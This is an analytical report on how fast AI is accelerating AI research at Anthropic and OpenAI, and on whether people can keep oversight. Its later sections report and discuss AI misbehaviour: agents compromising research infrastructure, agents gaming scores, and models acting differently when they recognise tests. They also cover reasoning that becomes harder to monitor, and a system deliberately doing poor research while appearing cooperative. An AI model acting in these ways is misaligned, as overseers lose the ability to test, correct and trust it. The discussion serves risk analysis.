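The most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up work is a randomised trial. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI was making them faster.

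Early-2025 tools were much weaker than today's agents, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of AI now. The gap between what people believed and what was measured still matters, because many later estimates of uplift rely on people's beliefs about their own work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February 2026 METR said it considers these results very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up, because more developers were refusing to take part as they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

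Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand.

A trial can miss a large uplift if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take an hour each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 29 hours to 11, an uplift of 2.6. If the developer submits only the first nine tasks, the trial will show no uplift.

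METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. It also had trouble measuring time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Both problems will get worse as AI gets more useful.

The alternatives have their own biases. A February 2026 METR analysis used an AI judge to estimate how long a person would have needed for work that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR warned that this method probably overstates uplift, because the transcripts leave out everything people do without AI. The staff also tend to work on tasks they specialise in, which they could do faster than the average experienced engineer. Surveys are cheap and can cover any kind of work, but METR, which ran one in 2026, says people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

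### What Anthropic's code and survey figures imply

Anthropic's code contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The figure had been 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. In a staff survey in March 2026, the median respondent said AI had raised people's output fourfold.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asks Anthropic to publish the exact survey question and how long people spent answering it, and to say what its leaders believe the true figure is. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, used in the company's February 2026 risk report, for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

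The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the fourfold gain they reported would be just under threefold. There is no reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, so this comparison only roughly indicates how far off such answers could be.

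The code figure does not depend on anyone's impressions, but code is only part of research. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what an eightfold rise would imply for a researcher's total output. His simplest model is

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, and AI helps with nothing except code, then the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

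This model assumes a particular value for the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa found that changing it makes surprisingly little difference:

| Elasticity | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

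When extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to whatever is now holding them up. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if coding had become enormously faster, which would also have freed a lot of time for other work. When extra code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in speed can explain the same output. The differences in coding speed and time spent coding almost cancel out, so the implied speed-up of research overall is similar in both cases.

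The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa keeps it at one half for simplicity but admits being unsure about it. The same formula gives an uplift of 2 if the share is one third and 4.3 if it is 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before they had AI.

Lines of code also differ in value. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and one of Kwa's more detailed models gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. People may also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single check. An agent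 might speed up such work twentyfold but add very little to the research.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The uplift could be higher if AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis.

This does not mean that Anthropic's research as a whole was going 2.5 times faster. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall speed-up is roughly the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55, because research also needs computing power. By that formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times faster, and doubling its pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was "well short" of doubling its overall pace, which is therefore compatible with an uplift above 2. The statement is harder to reconcile with the survey, since a fourfold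 uplift would make research 2.1 times faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster, then ask why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with far more access than outsiders normally get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project lasted 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

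Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks whose goals can be stated clearly and whose results can be graded. METR said it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

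The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. As Brinsa explains, the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models in the comparison. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. One important choice was how to model the spread of task difficulty, since the index converts success on a collection of tasks into points on a single scale.

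When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is not real. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the later increase.

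Unreleased models were important to the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation is hard to maintain because the newer unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, and this combination still fits quite well. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model. dprkay suspects the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. This can't be settled from the graph, because it includes so few models and the errors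 in their scores are so large.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This figure is a judgement that METR describes as substantially uncertain. If it is right, and the pace was 1.9 times the old rate, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate.

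The interviews support both AI and non-AI explanations for the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason. dprkay notes that a third interviewee favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Staff also described "signs of life" in more autonomous AI work, but METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

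Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including figures on algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR agreed only to record this reason, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions do not hide a simple proof that AI caused the acceleration.

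METR disclosed two other limits on its independence. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

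Anthropic's own figures had already been close to METR's. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One indicator in that version implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

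### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised the productivity of Anthropic's researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra assumes that AI caused the whole doubling and makes three other assumptions.

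The first is that capability depends on two things multiplied together, training compute and the compute multipliers that researchers discover. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If c is the growth rate of training compute and m that of the multipliers, overall progress goes at a rate of c + m. Doubling it while compute grows as before requires the multipliers to grow at

2(c + m) − c = c + 2m

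which is 2 + c/m times their old rate. If compute used to contribute between half as much as the multipliers and the same amount, this comes to between 2.5 and 3, the range Cotra gives. To allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3.

The next assumption is that finding compute multipliers depends equally on labour and experiments, so that research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute follows its earlier trend, making discoveries 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

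Ideas also get harder to find, so an uplift that doubled the pace at first would not double it a few months later. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed by now is "maybe" about 10. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and Cotra says substantially more or less is plausible.

A tenfold uplift in this sense would achieve more than hiring ten times as many researchers. Cotra compares it to every researcher having ten days to think, read and write for each day that passes in the outside world.

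The answer depends on the starting figure. If progress had sped up by 1.4 times, as in METR's analysis of all developers, the same steps would require multipliers to grow 1.6 to 1.8 times faster and labour to rise 2.6- to 3.2-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to Kwa's estimate from the code figures, though Kwa described an earlier period and counted only coding. The answer also depends on the balance between labour and experiments. To make discoveries 2.5 times faster, labour would have to rise 6.3-fold if it counts for half of research effort, and 9.9-fold if it counts for 40%.

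Cotra finds support in informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, where staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. They may also have been thinking of tasks that suit AI, while Cotra's figure has to cover everything a researcher does.

Cotra writes that if AI's help keeps growing with its capabilities, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This requires each gain in capability to bring a large enough gain in research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues had earlier calculated that the loop would need a roughly ninefold uplift by the time of Claude Opus 4.8 to sustain its own acceleration. Cotra's tenfold figure is close to that, but it is for a later date, when Anthropic had more capable models and the required uplift would also have been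 higher.

Tom Davidson of Forethought is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he thinks the assessment is strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. If extra AI labour has already doubled the pace, then research cannot need labour and experiments in fixed proportions, contrary to one reading of the companies' past spending. A shortage of compute could still hold progress back later, once much more AI labour has to share it.

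### Whether reinforcement learning arrived late at Anthropic

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the acceleration. On Epoch AI's public index, the best available models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering.

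The 2024 change was mostly at OpenAI. Its models began improving faster, overtook the others and stayed ahead for a while, so the trend for the best models was nearly the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. That change looks similar, with the rate of improvement suddenly rising to about twice what it was and a roughly straight trend line before and after.

Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to help from coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up should need a different explanation. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again on top of reinforcement learning, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. But each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

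Epoch AI also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. On three of its measures, reasoning models made an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It cautions that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them.

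METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, as it accepts that causes other than AI probably had a large role in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to October 2026. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have kept it going by finding new improvements as the first ones ran out. METR had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used for each kind of training, so it could examine the rival explanation. But Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment, including METR's reasons for favouring AI.

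METR's finding about training compute does not refute nostalgebraist either. A company can use a larger share of its compute for reinforcement learning without the total growing any faster. If the share rose from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning would get 50 times as much compute from that change alone. This could speed up progress for a year or two, but the company could not repeat it, because the share could then at most double.

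*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the length of tasks that AI can complete, predicted on this basis that growth in that length would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of companies' compute. It reported that the length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of compute is already very high. If so, and if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should soon slow.

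OpenAI may provide better evidence for AI assistance. Its reinforcement learning speed-up came in 2024, and its researchers now use agents heavily. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured this use at the prices customers pay. If agents are speeding up research, OpenAI's progress should have accelerated a second time.

On one measure, AI has already sped up AI research. OpenAI published results for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on how well each predicts unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. The measure is the log-perplexity of base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later reinforcement learning, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year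 after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

A late switch to reinforcement learning cannot directly explain this, because the models had not yet undergone any. AI assistance is one possible cause, but larger pretraining runs, or more and better code in the training data, would also lower log-perplexity. Working out how much of the fall came from better methods would require comparing models that used the same amount of compute. A sevenfold change in this slope also does not mean research is going seven times faster, because useful ability does not improve at a fixed rate as log-perplexity falls.

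Even if nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration would be evidence that one part of the loop is stronger than Davidson had thought. He points out that reinforcement learning made progress easier, so a given amount of research effort produced more capability. This applies whether or not AI supplied the effort, but it would not show that AI's help is growing.

### Data that would separate the explanations

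The competing explanations predict different things about models that developers have yet to release and about data they already hold.

| | AI assistance | Late reinforcement learning | A jump from one larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace from here | Rises as its models get better at research | Stays level, then slows as reinforcement learning reaches its maximum share of compute | Returns to the old rate |
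| OpenAI's index scores in 2026 | Speed up for a second time | Show no second change | Depend on when it trains larger models |
| Base models trained with equal compute | Improve faster than before | Improve at the old rate | Improve at the old rate |

The last row may be the most useful, because it removes both reinforcement learning and the size of the training run from the comparison. Developers could test it by publishing the training compute used to reach each model's log-perplexity. The result would not prove that AI was the cause, since a company could also have hired better researchers or found an unusually good idea. Staff numbers over the same period would help estimate the effect of hiring, which dprkay guesses has been increasing the number of capabilities researchers by 1.5 to 2 times a year.

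Anthropic could also publish the share of its training compute used for reinforcement learning each quarter. Nostalgebraist's explanation would look much stronger if that share climbed steeply in late 2025 and the index followed, and weaker if the share had levelled off by the spring of 2026 while scores kept rising at the faster rate.

A company could test AI's contribution more directly by choosing some of its research teams at random, giving them only last year's models for a few months, and comparing their discoveries with those of the other teams. METR has considered a similar design for software developers, in which each person uses AI for all of their tasks or for none, but expects that fewer people would agree to take part. An employer could assign its staff to such a trial, but doing so would slow down some of its own research.

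## Whether people could keep control

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before late 2025. The people who check those models still read and think at human speed. If they fall behind, an AI system could help build successors that nobody properly understands, even though people still have the authority to stop it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI's work for errors. Its term "oversight gap" means the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can widen this gap because AI systems doing research produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to check, while a company that needs fewer human researchers has fewer people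 to check them. Those who remain may also lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Automation could narrow the gap too. AI agents leave logs of what they do, and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. If agents do the routine work, researchers have more time for oversight. But a company could use that time to build more capable models instead.

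### How speed makes mistakes harder to correct

People learn about a new model partly by using it and seeing what goes wrong. Ord warns that if the jumps between releases grew larger, people would lose the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrive. If a company releases a model every six months and its progress becomes twice as fast, each release brings what used to be a year's progress. The company could keep the jumps at their old size by releasing every three months, but it would then have half as long to test each model.

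Faster progress also widens leads. If the rate of progress doubled, a rival six months behind would be a year behind as measured by the old rate, and at ten times the old rate it would be five years behind. Ord thinks this makes it more likely that one developer will take everything. A large lead could also help safety, because the leader could stop for a few months without being overtaken. But the leader would have to want to stop, and everyone else would depend on its decision.

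### How successors could inherit a flaw

A model is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. Today's models occasionally do not, and Anthropic warns that these rare failures could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. A model that does AI research may write training data, design rewards and judge answers, and it can accidentally pass on a flaw through any of these tasks. Ord also suggests that a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system after it.

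A simple calculation shows why the number of generations matters. If each new generation has a chance p of acquiring a serious flaw that testing misses, the chance of at least one such flaw in n generations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a developer has a 2% chance of missing a flaw in each generation, and it builds two generations a year, it has about a 4% chance of missing at least one flaw that year. If AI allows it to build twenty, the chance rises to 33%. This assumes that the chances are independent. The real risk could be lower, because later tests might catch an old flaw, or higher, because a flawed model might help to design the tests for the next one.

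Testing may also be getting less reliable. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who joined OpenAI almost five years ago, argues that models recognise their situation so well that developers are losing the ability to test how they would behave unobserved. Claude Fable 5.2's suspicious behaviour in the vending-machine simulation is a mild example. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test might still behave badly when it trains a successor, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

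Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, a method called chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, which takes a significant amount of computing power.

Some of the concern about Astra was about its design. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra used a more efficient architecture with "recurrent depth", in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly. This could let the model do more of its work without writing it down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and that strengthening monitoring was a core research goal.

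Whatever the cause in Astra's case, a self-improvement loop could easily make this problem worse. An AI system searching for compute multipliers would keep any design that gave more capability for the same computing power. Unless people had made readability part of the score, it would keep such a design even if the model's reasoning became harder to read.

### Using AI to make the next AI safe

Optimists reply that AI could also speed up safety research. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, describes a plan in which developers control the motives and options of today's AI systems well enough to use their labour to help make the next generation safe. Each generation only has to be safe enough to help with the next, so people do not need to work out in advance how to control a superintelligence.

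Carlsmith also argues that an AI system could have motives very unlike a person's and still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. This is a direct answer to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such motives would be catastrophic. If Carlsmith is right, developers need AI systems to behave dependably only in a limited range of situations, which is much easier than giving them a perfect copy of human values. That range would grow, however, as people gave AI systems more of the research to do.

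Anthropic's weak-supervisor study gives some support to both sides. Its agents made rapid progress on a problem in safety research but also found ways to game the score that none of the researchers had predicted. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. If so, a loop that improves whatever it can measure would improve capabilities faster than safety. They recommend that companies separately track how much AI helps each kind of research.

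People would also need a way to check the safety research without trusting the system that produced it. A subtly misaligned model could write a convincing but wrong argument that its successor was safe. Testing a safety method on models with known flaws would give people better evidence than reading such an argument.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and could not assume safety research would keep up. It is still trying to build an automated AI researcher, partly because such a system could work on safety. Anthropic thinks AI systems might find solutions people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they found none. But it accepts that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell whether alignment was getting better or worse.

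### Whether a system would build a successor it could not align

Most arguments about recursive self-improvement rely on the premise that a capable AI system with goals would improve itself, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable successor would threaten the system that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people. When he writes that AI systems fear or want things, he means only that they would act as if they did.

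In Salib's example, an AI system whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on. Giving the successor the same goal might not help. If the original system gets credit only for clips it makes itself, an exact copy of that goal gives the successor credit only for its own clips. The two systems then compete for steel, and the successor is better at competing.

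Even if an AI system and its successor shared a goal, a problem would remain, because systems develop intermediate goals as they learn, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. People cannot yet reliably find these goals inside a neural network, and an AI system would have the same difficulty. Some readers objected that a system would still be the same system after modifying itself. Salib replied that the modification could still change its goals, and that the new version would then try to keep the new ones.

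Whether an AI system goes ahead with improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. A system that can improve itself may go ahead if it does not recognise the danger, but it has reason to wait if it recognises the danger and cannot yet align a successor. Salib thinks systems are more likely to recognise the danger before they can solve alignment, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to see the danger, while alignment is still difficult even for people. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, at least if the choice is left to AI systems.

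Competition could still lead a system to build a risky successor if it expected a rival system to do so first, much as AI companies race one another now. Salib answers that AI systems may find it easier than people do to make and keep agreements, and he cites research in algorithmic game theory.

In *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (December 5, 2026), the LessWrong user frmsaul accepted that AI systems might refuse to build successors but gave reasons why they might not. One is that human values may be unusually "narrow", just as people tolerate a narrower range of temperatures than robots do. People could see a future as a disaster if it lacked one thing they cared about. A machine with broader values might be satisfied with a successor that was only roughly like it, so its alignment problem would be easier.

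Another, more practical objection to Salib's argument is that people at AI companies decide to build the next model, and the current one helps because they tell it to. A system that refused would probably not prevent its own replacement, since the company could retrain it or use another model. If a successor is coming anyway, a system that wanted to protect its goals might prefer to help build it so that it could influence the result. Salib's argument is strongest for a system that controls its own resources and can choose whether a successor exists.

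Current behaviour is weak evidence for or against Salib's argument. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research, and progress shows no sign of levelling off, but today's models may not have the lasting goals the argument requires. If a system with such goals did appear, its reluctance to improve its successors would do little to help people keep control. It might deliberately do poor research while appearing to cooperate, or build a successor to pursue its own goals rather than theirs.

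### What happened when OpenAI restricted its models

OpenAI had to slow some of its research in the summer of 2026 after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20, it temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, though it allowed some other work to resume sooner. Computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

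On August 7, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI confined it to more secure research environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of such concerns. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on August 18 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI later released Astra.

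In the week after the August 7 restrictions, the amount of computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Other models' allocation rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of that fall. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, but they show how large a part Astra had in it. If A is Astra's allocation before the restrictions and O is that of all other models, then

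0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O was about 2.9 times A. Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power, and the total fell by only about 2%.

The shift to other models after the August restrictions shows that restricting a single model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole. It doesn't mean the restrictions failed, since they were meant to secure one model. How much such a restriction slows the loop depends on how much less useful the replacement work is, which the allocation figures don't measure. The July shutdown reduced reinforcement learning much more because it affected the service that many projects shared. OpenAI concluded that discussions about pacing AI should also cover where the freed computing power goes.

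### The thresholds that companies have set

AI companies have tried to decide in advance how much automation of research would require extra care. Their thresholds measure different things.

| Threshold | What meets it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Met, the company said in November 2026 |
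| OpenAI, High | Help equivalent to giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Met by GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Not met by GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's definitions come from its April 2025 safety framework, which requires strong security for a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A doubling of the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google also has thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. FutureSearch reports that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, and gives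 about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

Anthropic's threshold has been the hardest to apply. Cotra explains that the company only has to expect the doubling, not observe it. It also has to be plausible that AI's work on research caused the doubling, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The doubling is measured against the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI was contributing much. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, so its estimate of about two would be too high if Anthropic had sustained a faster rate during some earlier period.

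Anthropic reports on these risks every few months, and METR has reviewed two of the reports. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low. METR agreed, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the report's own evidence inadequate and said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

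In its next report, published in August, the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests could no longer distinguish between models because they all scored too close to the maximum. Kinniment and colleagues describe the same difficulty with public models. This is a serious problem for any threshold, because a company has to be able to measure a change before it can respond to it.

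METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. The disagreement was partly about wording, since Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, while METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

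METR published this review on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old rate, it made as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in more than seven months. Even a careful review can therefore describe models that the company has already replaced.

Outside review also depends on what the company allows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions. For the later study of acceleration, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, but readers still could not see most of the best evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the trust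 that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet its threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company already had. On November 10, in an amended stock market filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This is a weaker claim than METR's estimate, but either would be enough under Anthropic's rule.

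Meeting a threshold may change how a company manages risk without slowing the company down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and that recursive self-improvement is central to its business. He says Anthropic also warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

### Proposals to slow the loop

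Support for slowing down has grown. In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for a slower pace, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told reporters that fully autonomous self-improvement was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun of Cornell University was calmer, noting that people have for years used AI models to help build the next ones. The proposals for slowing down differ mainly in what they would limit and how anyone would check compliance.

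Anthropic favours a verified pause, in which leading developers in several countries would stop under the same conditions and each could confirm that the others had stopped. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did so. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less because another company would take the lead.

Verification is the main obstacle to a pause. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that its chips have many other uses, and that a developer who secretly continued could gain an enormous advantage. Countries have verified arms agreements before, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the systems and trust took decades. A pause would also need rules for when it started and ended, and someone to settle disputes. Even a verified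 halt to large training runs could leave developers free to improve the harness, which needs far less computing power. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* adds that more time will not be enough if people cannot find out how models behave when they think nobody is watching.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on the limits, which could change over time, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

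Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time between eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is a single number that developers can calculate with little computation, and models take longer to approach its limit than to approach the maximum score on most benchmarks.

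Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures four days later and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. He objected, however, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could leave its base model unchanged and still make the resulting system much better at research, through further training or a better harness, so the self-improvement loop would continue where perplexity could not measure it.

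Ord lists a related option, a speed limit on how much capability may rise each month. This would limit the pace of the loop directly, but regulators would first have to measure that pace. Even with unusual access to the company, reasonable analyses of Anthropic's data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. A company accused of going twice as fast as the limit could therefore reasonably argue that it had barely exceeded it. With limits set at a fixed level of ability, regulators would not have to estimate a rate, but they would still need tests that the strongest models could not saturate.

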